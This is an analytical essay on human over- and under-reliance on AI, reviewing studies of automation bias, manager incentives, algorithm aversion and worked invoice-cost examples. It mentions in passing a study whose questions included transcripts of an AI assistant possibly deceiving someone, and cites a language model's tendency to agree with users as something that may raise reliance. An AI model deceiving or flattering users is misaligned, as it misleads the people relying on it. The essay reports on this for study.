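Skitka and colleagues suggested several reasons why people over-trust computers. People save effort where they can, and a computer that monitors the gauges makes it easy for them to stop watching. People also tend to work less hard and feel less responsible when they share a task with a group, and they may treat the computer as a member of the group. They may also defer to the computer as an authority that knows more than they do.

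Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded in a 2010 review that complacency about automation appears mainly when other tasks compete for a person's attention. They found it in experts as well as novices, and practice alone did not remove it. A manager who approves payments between meetings is in much the same position as a pilot watching several displays.

A run of correct answers can also make people less careful. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures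 were 82% and 46%.

Experience clearly helped, but even the best group was wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The drop in accuracy overstates the harm, though, because the experiment compared wrong suggestions with right ones rather than with no suggestion, and the right ones presumably raised accuracy.

Warnings have had mixed results. Skitka's students knew that the computer could be wrong and followed it anyway. But *Check the box!*, a paper on AI in hiring, describes a flight simulation in which participants did better after the experimenters explained automation bias and encouraged them to verify the system. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the wider literature and doubted that training or instructions could prevent the bias. Crews in the flight simulation were as prone to it as people working alone, so adding a second approver may help a firm less than it expects.

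One explanation for these results is that a reminder to check helps people who would otherwise not look, but does less for someone who sees the conflicting evidence and still assumes the machine is right. That person needs to know when the machine fails. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* lists, among the possible remedies, training users on how reliable the system is in particular situations and showing them how uncertain an output is.

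The evidence on responsibility is also mixed. *Check the box!* cites a flight simulation in which making people responsible for their overall performance or accuracy reduced the bias. When Mosier and colleagues imposed accountability on professional pilots, it made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people. Imposed accountability might also have had less effect on pilots because they already take responsibility for a flight as part of the job. If so, a firm might gain more by making junior reviewers answerable for errors than by reminding senior accountants of a duty they already accept.

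### Can better AI lead to worse decisions?

If people make less effort when an aid is reliable, improving the aid could make the final decisions worse. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* makes this argument with a model of recruitment. An AI scores each candidate, and the recruiter can either follow the score or check the candidate. Checking always reveals the right answer but takes effort C, on a scale where a correct decision is worth 1. It is therefore worthwhile only when the chance that the AI is wrong about that candidate is greater than C. A better AI gives more candidates a score that looks safe to follow, so the recruiter checks fewer of them.

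In the model, the AI's score s lies between 0 and 1. Its probability density is as^(a−1) for good candidates and the mirror image for bad ones, where a higher a means a more accurate AI. If half the candidates are good, the AI alone is right in a share 1 − 2^(−a) of cases. With C at 0.1, the model gives these results for a equal to 1, 2, 3 and 5:

| Accuracy of the AI alone | Candidates decided without checking | Wrong decisions overall |
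|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 75% | 20% | 1.0% |
| 87.5% | 59% | 1.6% |
| 96.9% | 90% | 0.7% |

Raising the AI's accuracy from 75% to 87.5% increases the error rate by more than half. The rate falls again with further improvement, because the AI makes so few mistakes that checking hardly matters.

The recruiter in this model knows exactly how reliable the AI is and checks less because checking is no longer worth the effort to them, not because they are biased. The firm might agree, since less checking also saves the recruiter's time. The result depends on Dell'Acqua's simplifying assumption that checking always reveals the truth, but real recruiters often get it wrong even when they try.

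To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to screen 44 applications each for a software job. They had to judge only the applicants' mathematical ability, which Dell'Acqua knew from an international skills survey. Some recruiters had no AI, while others had one that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% or almost always, and their instructions stated how accurate it was. The main analysis covers the last 32 applications, which followed a practice period with feedback.

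The weaker AI did make people work harder. Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 30 seconds on each application, against 19 seconds with the 85% AI and 20 seconds with none. Because the 85% AI barely changed the time recruiters spent, the experiment gives better evidence that a mediocre AI increases people's effort than that a good one reduces it.

Recruiters without AI were right 72.3% of the time, compared with 75.4% for those with the weaker AI and 74.4% for those with the stronger one. The one-point difference between the two AI groups could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). On a ten-point scale that also counted recruiters' confidence, the group with the weaker AI scored about 0.2 points higher, a difference on the border of statistical significance. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate. Collins adds that the instructions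 described the two AIs in different words, such as "performing well" and "performing very well", so it isn't clear what the recruiters reacted to.

Collins's more damaging point is that the stronger AI would have been right 85% of the time if the recruiters had always followed it. Their changes lowered that to 74%. In every 100 applications, they overturned about 11 more correct recommendations than wrong ones. Whether or not they paid less attention, they relied on the AI too little. The experiment is often cited as a warning about over-delegation, but its accuracy figures support delegating more, and a firm that knew the 85% figure would have done better to leave the recruiters out.

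### Confidence in oneself, and how to measure overreliance

Reliance on AI also depends on what people think of their own ability. In *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (2024), Caplin, Deming and colleagues asked 732 people to estimate the chance that the person in each of 160 photographs was over 21. Some of them saw an AI's estimate for half of the photographs and knew the AI was better than the average person but worse than the best.

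The AI raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from 65.5%, but 68% of the people who had it would have done better by copying it every time. How much it helped depended partly on calibration, which Caplin and colleagues measure as the gap between a person's average confidence and their accuracy. Among people of equal ability, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained about 1.4 percentage points more from the AI.

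Less confident people suffered more when the AI was wrong, and more confident people when it was right. So a worker can over-rely on an AI because they underrate themselves, even if they judge the AI correctly. Making the AI seem less human would not obviously fix that. In this experiment, though, about 80% of people were overconfident, which would push most of them towards relying too little.

The link between calibration and gains from AI is weaker among professionals. In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026), one of Caplin's co-authors, reanalysed X-ray readings by 227 radiologists, whose average accuracy was 90.1% without AI and 90.6% with it. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those one standard deviation better calibrated improved by about half a percentage point more. This result fell just short of significance (p = 0.054) when Martin gave every radiologist equal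 weight. It is also only an association, so it does not show that calibration training would help.

Language models have made overreliance harder to measure. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats overreliance as a behavior, distinct from the feeling of trust. A simple measure is how often people adopt wrong advice. But they might have given a wrong answer anyway, so the measure needs a comparison group that works on the same cases without help.

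*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared people who answered questions unaided with a group of 46 who first saw the two most likely answers from GPT-5-mini, a language model, and a short explanation of each. The questions were ones on which the model had low confidence. They covered material ranging from long reading passages to transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving someone.

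| | Accuracy without help | Accuracy with the AI's two suggestions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions the AI got right | 43.5% | 60.9% | +17.4 points (p = 0.006) |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 19.3% | 24.6% | +5.3 points (p = 0.213) |

Xu and colleagues read this as overreliance, because people benefited clearly only when the AI was right. They also report that people adopted the AI's suggestion 61% of the time when it was wrong. That is close to the 65% in the flight simulator, but the two studies differ in how people with the aid compared to people without it. On events that the computer failed to flag, the error rate of Skitka's students was 38 percentage points higher than that of students without the computer. When the AI was wrong, the error rate of Xu's participants was about five points lower than that of unaided people, a difference that could be due to chance.

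This is probably because the students could have found the right answer by looking at a gauge, while the questions in the newer study were hard for everyone. Much of the 61% may therefore not be overreliance, because a reasonable check might not have helped. It is also uncertain whether the AI helped less when it was wrong, because the gap of about 12 points between the two gains is not quite statistically significant given the reported margins of error.

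Wrong suggestions clearly misled some people. Xu and colleagues identified 15 questions that most unaided people answered correctly but most assisted people got wrong after seeing two wrong suggestions. Several of these questions were tedious, and people seem to have used the suggestions as a shortcut. On another 20 questions, most people failed to adopt a correct suggestion that was on the screen. Suggestions helped most when they were easy to check, for example when they directed a reader to the relevant part of a long text. A firm could apply this to its reviews by having the invoice agent display, next to each amount, the line of the purchase order it relied on.

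### What a fluent explanation might add

The evidence from cockpits and hospitals shows that people can over-rely on machines that don't seem human, but seeming human could still make over-reliance more likely.

Defenders of the first view can point out that a cockpit warning is a few words long, whereas a language model can produce a polite, well-organised argument for a wrong answer. Ibrahim and colleagues list features that could increase reliance, including a conversational manner, a confident tone, citations and a tendency to agree with the user. They argue that people may mistake polish for reliability. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the idea that fluent language strengthens automation bias plausible, but found no studies that tested it directly. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised study in which physicians showed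 automation bias with a language model. That study shows that the bias persists with language models, but not that they make it worse.

Incident reports don't settle the matter either. Ibrahim and colleagues used three language models to classify 1,339 entries from 2015 to 2025 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. The number of incidents involving overreliance rose as AI spread, but they describe its share of the total as sustained over the decade. If chatbots had made people far more credulous, one might expect that share to have jumped when chatbots arrived. But the database contains only what somebody noticed and reported, and when a reviewer misses an error, often nobody else notices it.

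The rival view's account of the causes also has a weakness. Skitka and colleagues partly explained automation bias by how people behave towards other people, such as slackening in a group, sharing out responsibility and deferring to authority. If people do this with a computer because they treat it a little like a colleague, giving it a name and a job title could make the bias worse. But people may slacken simply because something else is doing the work, just as most don't inspect every plate from a dishwasher.

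Fluency is also different from humanlikeness. A textbook can explain a wrong answer fluently without seeming like a person, and an explanation may persuade a manager because it contains reasons, not because it sounds human. An experiment that compares a chatbot with a bare warning light would vary both fluency and humanlikeness, so it couldn't separate their effects.

A better experiment would give invoice reviewers the same advice in one of two forms, either an unnamed table of results or messages from a named assistant that writes in the first person. Half of each group would also get an explanation, with the same facts and reasons in both groups, and a third group would work without AI. The researchers would plant some errors that the AI misses and some that it marks as correct. They would also count how often reviewers reject correct advice, since a design that makes people reject everything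 would otherwise look like a success. They would ask reviewers how humanlike the source seemed, because a name and a friendly tone sometimes barely change that.

If the rival view is right, both AI groups will miss more errors than the unaided group, and by about the same amount. The first view predicts more missed errors with the named assistant. Detecting that difference would take a large study. If reviewers with the plain source miss 41% of errors, as the students did, and those with the humanlike source miss 51%, the researchers would need about 390 people with each source to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level, assuming each person sees one planted error. Skitka and colleagues had about 40 in each group, which was easily enough to distinguish 41% from 3%. If explanations increase missed errors by the same amount whichever source gives them, the danger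 of language models comes from their fluency, and removing the name would do little to reduce it.

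## The case that incentives, not perceptions, drive over-delegation

A manager can know exactly how often an AI system fails and still give it too much work. The savings show up in this year's budget, while many of the errors surface later or cost somebody else money. Investors and rivals can see that a firm has adopted AI, but seldom how well it works. On this view, executives delegate too much because they benefit from it, and warning them about humanlike chatbots would do little good.

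Economists call this an agency problem. It arises when someone who makes decisions for other people gains from choices that leave those people worse off.

### A deployment that pays the manager and costs the firm

Suppose the manager of the invoice firm knows that its AI is right only 93% of the time, but only a fifth of the cost of errors reaches the manager's budget in the year used to judge their performance. Some suppliers take months to complain, auditors find other mistakes after the year has closed, and another department pays to fix many of the rest.

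| Arrangement | Cost per invoice to the firm | Cost per invoice in the manager's budget |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk | $10.00 | $6.80 |
| AI without review | $14.50 | $3.30 |
| AI with review that catches 60% of errors | $8.10 | $3.62 |

The most expensive arrangement for the firm looks cheapest in the manager's budget. At 100,000 invoices a year, replacing the clerk with the unreviewed AI appears to save $350,000 but costs the firm $450,000. If the manager's bonus is 2% of recorded savings, the firm also pays the manager $7,000 for making the change.

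The manager has no reason to pay for review either. A $2 check prevents $8.40 worth of errors per invoice, but only $1.68 of that would have come out of the manager's budget. If the firm charged the manager for at least about 24% of the cost of errors, the check would pay for itself in the manager's budget too, and the manager would choose AI with review, which is also the cheapest option for the firm. The firm would have to find the errors before it could charge for them, though.

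This manager looks like one who wrongly believes the AI is 97% accurate, since both expect to save $3.50 an invoice by replacing the clerk. A test showing 93% accuracy would distinguish them, because the mistaken manager would bring back the clerk or add a reviewer, while the other would change nothing.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) cites work by Bastani and Cachon showing that effective human oversight becomes prohibitively expensive to motivate as AI becomes more reliable. One likely reason is that when reviewers almost never find a mistake, the firm can't easily tell whether they are looking.

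### A quota for using AI

There is good field evidence that incentives can change how people use AI. In *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied a large medical-device company in China that opened an AI assistant to its non-production staff in March 2025. Only 14.8% tried it in the first month. The chief executive's office then required about 5,000 employees to submit at least 200 queries a month, and threatened to fine anyone who repeatedly fell short about 2% of average monthly pay.

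Among employees who used the assistant at all, 12% submitted exactly 200 queries and 95% submitted no more than 220. Questions that were repeated or unrelated to work made up 31% of all queries. After complaints, headquarters lowered the target to 100. Some branches adopted the change months before others, so Gong and colleagues could compare employees under the two targets in the same month. The lower target reduced queries by about 30%, and repeated or unrelated questions accounted for roughly 90% of the drop. Monthly sales among sales staff rose by 7%. The sales result is less certain than one from a randomised trial because branches chose when to switch, although sales had followed similar trends across branches beforehand.

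Employees could have done all this without changing their opinion of AI. Submitting junk queries is not over-delegation, though, because nobody acts on the answers. The study may be better evidence of how executives come to misjudge AI. Anyone who only counted queries would have seen a successful rollout, and headquarters changed the target without looking at what employees were asking. Incentives lower down in a firm can therefore give executives a sincere but mistaken view of how useful AI is.

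### Founders who agree about AI but delegate differently

If beliefs about AI determined how much people delegate, managers with similar beliefs would delegate similar amounts. Innessa Colaiacovo and Rembrand Koning examined this in *Delegating to AI*, a Harvard Business School working paper from June 2026. They asked 199 founders of North American technology startups how often AI could handle customer-service inquiries as well as a skilled person. The founders then rated how likely they would be to delegate the work to a person working with AI (74.2% on average), a person alone (42.2%) and AI alone (39.3%). They rated each option separately, so the figures add up to more than 100%.

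Colaiacovo and Koning also randomly gave each founder either optimistic or pessimistic information about how well AI performs in customer service. Compared with the pessimistic information, the optimistic information raised founders' estimates of AI's performance by about 5 percentage points and their willingness to delegate to AI alone by about 4 points. But beliefs about performance explained less than half of the variation in willingness to delegate. Even founders who agreed that AI matched a skilled person on about half of inquiries differed sharply in whether they would let it work alone.

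This is consistent with incentives playing a role, but it is weak evidence that they do. Willingness to delegate rose almost as much as beliefs did, which suggests that changes in perception matter a good deal. The remaining variation could come from founders' attitudes to risk, worries about annoying customers, or careless survey answers. It also includes founders who would delegate less than their beliefs seem to justify.

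The agency argument also fits founders poorly, because they usually own a large part of the firm and so bear the losses from many of its mistakes. More than half of these firms had raised venture capital, which may put founders under some pressure to look lean, but a salaried manager would normally have more to gain from savings that don't last. The study didn't measure how well AI would have handled these firms' inquiries, so it cannot show which founders would have delegated too much.

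### When people want to believe the AI is capable

The agency argument assumes that people see the AI clearly and then act in their own interest. But people who want to hand over a decision also have a reason to think well of whoever will make it. *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) tested this in two experiments.

Participants chose between two real donations. By default, $5 would buy a mosquito net for one child, but they could switch to a $7 donation that would provide vitamin A for seven children. The researchers carried out one in ten of the decisions. Before choosing, participants could delegate the decision, some to an AI and others to another participant. Those who delegated would never learn the outcome. In the first experiment, which had 800 participants, mostly students, 17% delegated to the AI and 6.75% to the other person. In larger German and American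 samples, the figures were 27.8% and 18.3%.

In the second experiment, some people were also told that the choice was hypothetical. If people delegate to escape responsibility, they should do it more when a real donation is at stake, and participants were more likely to delegate to AI when the donation was real.

| | Hypothetical choice | Real choice |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated to AI | 25.9% | 29.7% |
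| Delegated to another person | 20.7% | 15.9% |
| Rating of AI's capability, out of 5, when AI was the delegate | 2.63 | 2.81 |
| Rating of AI's capability, out of 5, when a person was the delegate | 2.47 | 2.47 |

People rated AI as better at moral decisions when they had a real decision they could pass to it. Hüholt and Szech suggest that people talk themselves into this belief because it makes delegating look sensible instead of evasive. In the first experiment, 44% of those who delegated to the AI explained that it would make a better decision, but only 4% of those who delegated to a person said the same of that person. Yet Hüholt and Szech had trained the AI on the choices of participants who decided for themselves, so it was built to reproduce ordinary people's decisions. Participants didn't know this or anything else about how it worked.

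Ratings of AI's ability to feel emotions such as compassion and guilt also rose, from 1.70 to 1.83 out of 5, when the choice was real and AI was the delegate. The AI in these experiments had no name, face or friendly manner to make it seem humanlike. This matters for the first view because the ability to feel is part of perceived humanlikeness. A survey might find that managers who see AI as humanlike delegate more, when some of them see it that way because they want to delegate.

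These changes in belief were small. Even with a real choice, the average capability rating stayed below the middle of the scale. The result for feelings is weaker than the one for capability, because the feelings rating also rose by 0.06 among people who could delegate only to a person, though that could be chance. The donation had no right answer and cost participants nothing, so nobody in the experiment was over-delegating. A manager choosing whom to lay off might feel a similar wish to escape responsibility, but would also have a salary and a reputation to protect.

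The evidence is less clear on whether delegating to AI protects a reputation. Hüholt and Szech cite a study by Feier and colleagues in which people punished a decision-maker less for a bad outcome when the decision-maker had delegated to a machine rather than a person. They also cite Gogoll and Uhl, who found that onlookers rewarded people less for delegating to a machine. A manager who delegates to AI could therefore be blamed less if it fails, but also rewarded less for choosing it.

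### Do investors and rivals reward adoption?

The stock market does not seem to reward firms reliably for replacing people with AI. *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (Ma, 2026) describes research on hundreds of AI investments and layoff announcements by US public companies over five years. The average share-price reaction to AI layoffs was close to zero, though there were exceptions, such as the payments company Block, whose shares jumped. Managers may still cut jobs because they expect investors to approve, but if so, they are misjudging investors.

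Exaggerating AI use may be profitable for a while. *Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (2026) covers Chinese listed companies whose talk about AI exceeded their actual investment in it. Their shares made unusual gains soon after disclosure and lost ground six to twelve months later. An executive who collected a bonus or sold shares in between would have benefited. But this is evidence about what firms say, and a company can boast about AI without delegating much to it.

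Competition can also push firms to automate when nobody misjudges the technology. In the model by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, laid-off workers spend less, which hurts every firm in the sector. Suppose a task costs $100 with a person and $30 with AI, and each replaced worker reduces the sector's sales by $35. In a sector of ten equal firms, a firm that automates the task saves $70 but loses only $3.50 in sales. It keeps automating until fitting AI into one more task costs $66.50, whereas the ten firms together would do best to stop at $35. The sector automates too much, but each firm is still making the most profitable choice for itself, so it isn't over-delegating. Rivalry would have to work in some other way to explain over-delegation by a firm.

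Fear of being left behind could lead firms to delegate too much to AI. If all of a firm's rivals adopt AI, an executive can defend a failed adoption by pointing to them, but has no such defence for wrongly holding back. Several surveys cover this kind of pressure, but many of the organisations behind them sell AI products or advice.

The consultancy BCG surveyed 2,360 executives, including 640 chief executives. According to BCG's *As AI Investments Surge, CEOs Take the Lead* (2026), half of the chief executives believed their job stability depended on getting AI right. Only 6% of organisations planned to pull back if their AI investments failed to pay off within a year. But just 23% of American and 3% of Indian chief executives said they felt pressured to act on AI or risk falling behind. In every region, more chief executives were confident that AI would pay off than felt this pressure.

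A Harris Poll survey of 900 chief executives suggests more anxiety. Dataiku, an AI software company, commissioned it, according to Frontier Enterprise's *6 in 7 Singapore CEOs say AI could cost them their job*. TechRadar's *'CEOs are staking their jobs on AI'* reports that four in five worried about losing their jobs by the end of 2026 if their AI plans failed, and 56% thought competitors had stronger AI strategies. About three quarters said their boards were pressing them for meaningful returns. But in separate research, BCG found that only about a quarter of chief executives felt high pressure from stakeholders to deliver profits from AI within six months.

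The surveys asked different questions, which may explain some of the gap. Fear of being fired over a failed AI project should make an executive more careful about whether the project works. That fear leads to over-delegation only if boards notice a lack of adoption sooner than they notice errors. Impatient investors could make that more likely. BusinessWorld's *For CEOs this 2026* (2026) reports on a survey of more than 350 chief executives and 400 institutional investors by the advisory firm Teneo. It found that 53% of the investors expected returns from AI within six months, while 84% of the chief executives thought returns would take longer.

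### Cutting staff before the results are in

If firms waited for proof before cutting jobs, cuts should be more common where returns from AI were high. Gartner (2026), a research company that sells advice on technology, surveyed 350 executives at firms with at least $1 billion in revenue that were trying or using AI agents or other automation. About 80% reported reducing their workforce, and the rate was nearly the same whether returns were high or poor. This fits the idea that firms cut jobs before seeing results. But some firms with poor returns may have had good evidence when they made the cuts, or may have cut jobs for other reasons.

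Expected job losses across the wider economy are much smaller. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) draws on responses from 734 financial executives, mainly from a survey that Duke University runs with the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta. The answers implied that AI would reduce total employment by less than 0.4% in 2026, and half of the firms said AI would not replace any roles. In a KPMG survey of chief executives of large US companies, 9% planned AI-related job cuts in 2026 and 55% expected to hire more people because of AI (Axios, *More CEOs envision hiring than firing due to AI, CEO survey finds*, 2026).

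Baslandze and colleagues also report a finding that challenges the claim that executives judge AI accurately. The productivity gains that executives reported were larger than the gains implied by their own revenue and employment figures. Baslandze and colleagues think the extra revenue will probably come later. However, John Graham, a co-author, told Fortune (2026) that the gains executives see are more of a wish than a fact. If he is right, many executives sincerely overestimate what AI has done for them, and better incentives alone wouldn't correct that.

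Some firms may delegate to AI without making much of a decision. *The Emerging Agentic Enterprise* (Ransbotham, Kiron and colleagues, 2025) reports a BCG-sponsored survey of 2,102 people by *MIT Sloan Management Review*. It found that 35% of organisations had already adopted AI agents, many of them before they had a strategy for using them. One reason is that vendors add agents to software that firms already own. However, 76% of respondents saw these systems as more like a coworker than a tool, which gives some support to the view that perceptions drive over-delegation.

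### When only the label changes

Incentives don't easily explain why people would treat the same system differently when only its name or appearance changes. Neither change affects the savings, the error rate or the manager's bonus, so a manager who calmly weighed private gains against private costs should make the same choice.

A defender of the agency argument could reply that a label changes whom people blame. If a board forgives mistakes by an "AI employee" more readily than mistakes by software, the label reduces the manager's share of the cost of errors. In the invoice firm, the manager would drop the review if that share fell from 25% to 20%. The label would then affect the manager's decision through perceived accountability.

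That reply does not work for the experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, in which more people chose the AI for everything when it was called Morgan than when it was a black box. Participants earned money only for correct answers, so mistakes reduced their own earnings, and they had no boss to impress or colleague to blame.

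## The case that firms delegate too little

A firm that keeps people on work AI would do better may never notice its mistake, because its accounts don't show savings it failed to make. That mistake can be just as expensive as giving AI too much work, which eventually leads to wrong payments or angry customers. If the invoice firm's AI is 97% reliable, a manager who keeps the clerk pays $10 an invoice when the AI with a reviewer would cost $4.90. The firm loses $5.10 an invoice, more than the $4.50 it would lose by replacing the clerk with an unreviewed AI that is right 93% of the time.

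Seeing AI as humanlike could also lead firms to delegate too little. A manager who expects an AI to fail in the ways people fail may take one bizarre answer as proof that it is useless.

### Giving up on an algorithm after it errs

The best-known evidence of algorithm aversion comes from five experiments in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). Participants forecast real outcomes, such as how well business students had done, and chose whether a person's forecasts or a statistical model's would determine their bonus. In most of the studies, that person was the participant. Before choosing, participants saw how the model did on practice cases, how the person did, both, or neither. The model was more accurate in every study. People's forecasts had 15–29% more error than the model's for student performance and 90–97% more for rankings of US states by number of airline passengers.

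Participants who had watched the model were less likely to bet on it. This was true even of those who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% of whom had seen the model do better. In the first study, average confidence in the model was about 3.1 out of 5 among people who hadn't seen it perform and 2.6 among those who had. Seeing their own, larger errors did not significantly lower people's confidence in themselves.

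High expectations may be part of the reason. In the largest study, participants with no practice expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, when it got about six right. Those who had watched it still expected about 15. So people can greatly overestimate an algorithm's accuracy and still use it too little, because the choice also depends on how they rate the alternative and how they feel about a machine's mistakes. Participants also thought people were better than the model at learning from mistakes. They may be right if the model is a fixed formula, but that doesn't make a person's next forecast more accurate than the model's.

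A follow-up study, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2020), found that people will use an algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. A firm could win over reluctant managers this way, but their changes may be bad. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), a field experiment on software that recommends when shops should reorder stock, found that store managers put off orders the system recommended and rushed to order when it recommended nothing. Some managers may have known things the software didn't account for, such as the date of a local festival, so some overrides may not have been mistakes.

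### When people prefer the algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found nearly the opposite. Participants estimated something, received advice and could then revise their estimate. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph and then received the same advice, 163 pounds. On average, they moved 45% of the way toward the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm and 30% when they thought it came from other people. Results were similar for forecasts of song rankings and romantic attraction. When participants chose whose estimate would determine their bonus, 88% chose an algorithm's over another participant's, and 66% chose an algorithm's over their own.

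The two sets of results are compatible. Participants in Logg and colleagues' experiments had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. In the earlier studies, people who hadn't seen the model perform also preferred it or were roughly indifferent. A firm might therefore trust a new AI too much at first and too little after its first visible error.

People can prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's and still use it too little. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues told some participants that the algorithm's advice drew on 314 people's estimates. By the researchers' standard, participants should have adopted the advice outright, but they gave it a weight of only 0.34.

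Seventy US national security professionals gave less weight to advice than an online sample did, whether the advice came from people or an algorithm. When it came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the online sample's. The study measured accuracy on only three events, so this is weak evidence about experts in general, but a firm's most experienced accountants could benefit least from good software.

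Attitudes also depend on the task. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) describes a meta-analysis of 163 studies covering 93 kinds of decision. People preferred AI only when they thought that it was more capable than humans and that the task didn't require attention to individual circumstances. A manager might therefore let AI forecast sales but not screen job applicants, even if tests showed it was equally reliable at both. The meta-analysis only explains preferences, though, and preferring a person can be sensible when a customer or applicant values talking to one.

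### A strange answer from a parenting chatbot

Dewey, a chatbot on the website ParentData.org, answers questions about pregnancy and raising children. It matches each question to a list of prewritten ones and shows the answer to the closest match. When the match is wrong, the parent gets advice about something else. Dreyfuss and Raux used these failures to test whether people judge an AI's mistakes by how human the mistakes look.

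The researchers collected pairs of real conversations in which users had asked the same question and received equally useless answers. Parents rated how likely a reasonable person would be to misunderstand the question in the same way. When users asked which car seat to buy, for instance, one answer explained where to install the seat and another discussed brands of baby food. Neither answer helps, but only the one about installation looks like a mistake a person might make.

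In the experiment, 905 people who had or were expecting children each read three useful answers from Dewey followed by two useless ones. The useless answers were relatively reasonable for 451 participants and stranger for the other 454. Participants' estimates of Dewey's accuracy fell by 80% more after the stranger answers. Participants then chose between a link to Dewey and a link to a large collection of parenting articles. Dewey was chosen by 49% of those who saw the reasonable errors and 39% of those who saw the strange ones (p = 0.005). Over the next three weeks, about 15 people in the first group (3.3%) and 6 in the second (1.3%) used Dewey, so that difference is much less certain.

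Most of Dewey's answers were useful, and Dreyfuss and Raux argue that the strangeness of an error revealed little about Dewey's overall quality. But the articles were also free and good, so parents who chose them weren't necessarily making a mistake. The experiment shows that the type of error can put people off a mostly accurate AI, but it doesn't show that those people ended up worse off.

It also doesn't show that a humanlike appearance made the reaction worse, because everyone saw the same chatbot. That idea comes from the theory of human projection, in which a humanlike design makes people rely more on what they know about humans. In the experiments on algorithm aversion, people were more forgiving of human forecasters than of the model, so seeming human may also help an AI. Both effects could occur together, since people might forgive a humanlike AI for an ordinary mistake but judge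 it more harshly for a bizarre one.

Bizarre errors can be better for a firm than plausible ones because reviewers notice them more often. Suppose two AI systems are each right on 93% of invoices. The first makes absurd mistakes, such as matching a catering bill to an order for forklift parts, and a $2 review catches 95% of them. The second makes plausible mistakes, and the same review catches 30%. With review, the first system costs $3.20 an invoice and the second costs $12.30, compared with $10 for the clerk. A manager who judged errors by how human they looked might reject the first system, delegating too little, and keep the second, delegating too much.

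### Managers who hold AI back

Researchers followed 875 store managers and found signs that the managers' willingness to delegate to AI polarised over time. They used a hidden Markov model, a statistical method, to infer this unobserved willingness from the managers' series of decisions. Managers who recognised the AI's capability worked with it more over time, while others reduced its role. Managers' assessments of the AI affected how much they delegated, which in turn affected their later assessments. A sceptical manager could therefore stay sceptical, because delegating less gives them fewer chances to see the AI do well.

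Managers who were more willing to delegate also tended to perform better. That fits with reluctant managers delegating too little, but better managers may be quicker to adopt useful tools.

Managers can also resist AI for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy. In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned about 2,000 managers in the US and UK to watch a two-minute video. It presented either evidence that AI raises productivity, evidence that it displaces workers, or neutral facts about AI companies.

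The video about job losses reduced managers' intentions to adopt AI or argue for it by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. About two thirds of the managers who saw it scored below the neutral group's average. They also planned to employ fewer people, by about 0.2 standard deviations. If they had seen AI mainly as a cheap replacement for staff, we would expect them to want more AI, not less, along with fewer employees. The productivity video had no clear average effect, perhaps because most managers already thought well of AI, but it made managers whose teams seldom used AI more willing to promote it.

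A manager who wants to protect a team could therefore turn down a system that would benefit the firm. This is the reverse of the agency problem in the previous section, and it can arise without AI or anything humanlike. Merritt and colleagues cite a study of Pakistani football factories by Atkin and colleagues, in which workers slowed the adoption of a cost-saving technology by misleading owners about it.

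The experiment measured intentions shortly after a video, not later decisions, and it didn't test whether AI would have done the work well. Before the videos, more than 70% of the managers felt positive about AI, and about three quarters said their teams used it at least weekly, which is hard to reconcile with widespread aversion. If firms with managers like these delegate too little, it is probably because they use AI for the wrong tasks or ignore its good advice, not because they refuse to use it.

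### Too much and too little in the same firm

People can rely on AI too little and too much in the same job. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) examined 1,440 decisions about whether to adopt an AI's suggestion while answering questions. People missed 3.7% of their opportunities to benefit from correct suggestions, and the AI misled them in 1.5% of cases. When people and the AI disagreed, the AI's stated confidence was almost no help in telling who was right.

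Fixed and opposite views can also cancel out in an average. *In Praise of Computation* found that people split about evenly between choosing a human and choosing an algorithm across a range of settings. In *Do People Like Algorithms?*, at least a third of the people surveyed had a clear preference that didn't change when they were given brief information.

Suppose the invoice firm has no reviewer and handles equal numbers of simple and complicated invoices. The AI gets 99% of the simple ones and 93% of the complicated ones right, while the clerks still get 98% of both right. The firm should give the AI only the simple invoices, which make up half the work. But half of its managers give the AI every invoice, and the other half give it none.

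| | Simple invoices | Complicated invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Cost with a clerk | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| Cost with the AI | $2.50 | $14.50 |
| Loss when a manager chooses wrongly | $7.50 | $4.50 |

The firm still delegates half of its invoices, which is the right share overall, but half of its decisions are wrong. The mistakes cost it an average of $3 an invoice, and most of that comes from the managers who delegate nothing. A survey of trust would show a moderate average, which would hide the problem. Making the AI friendlier might persuade some of the reluctant managers to use it, but if they then gave it every invoice, they would start losing money on the complicated ones.

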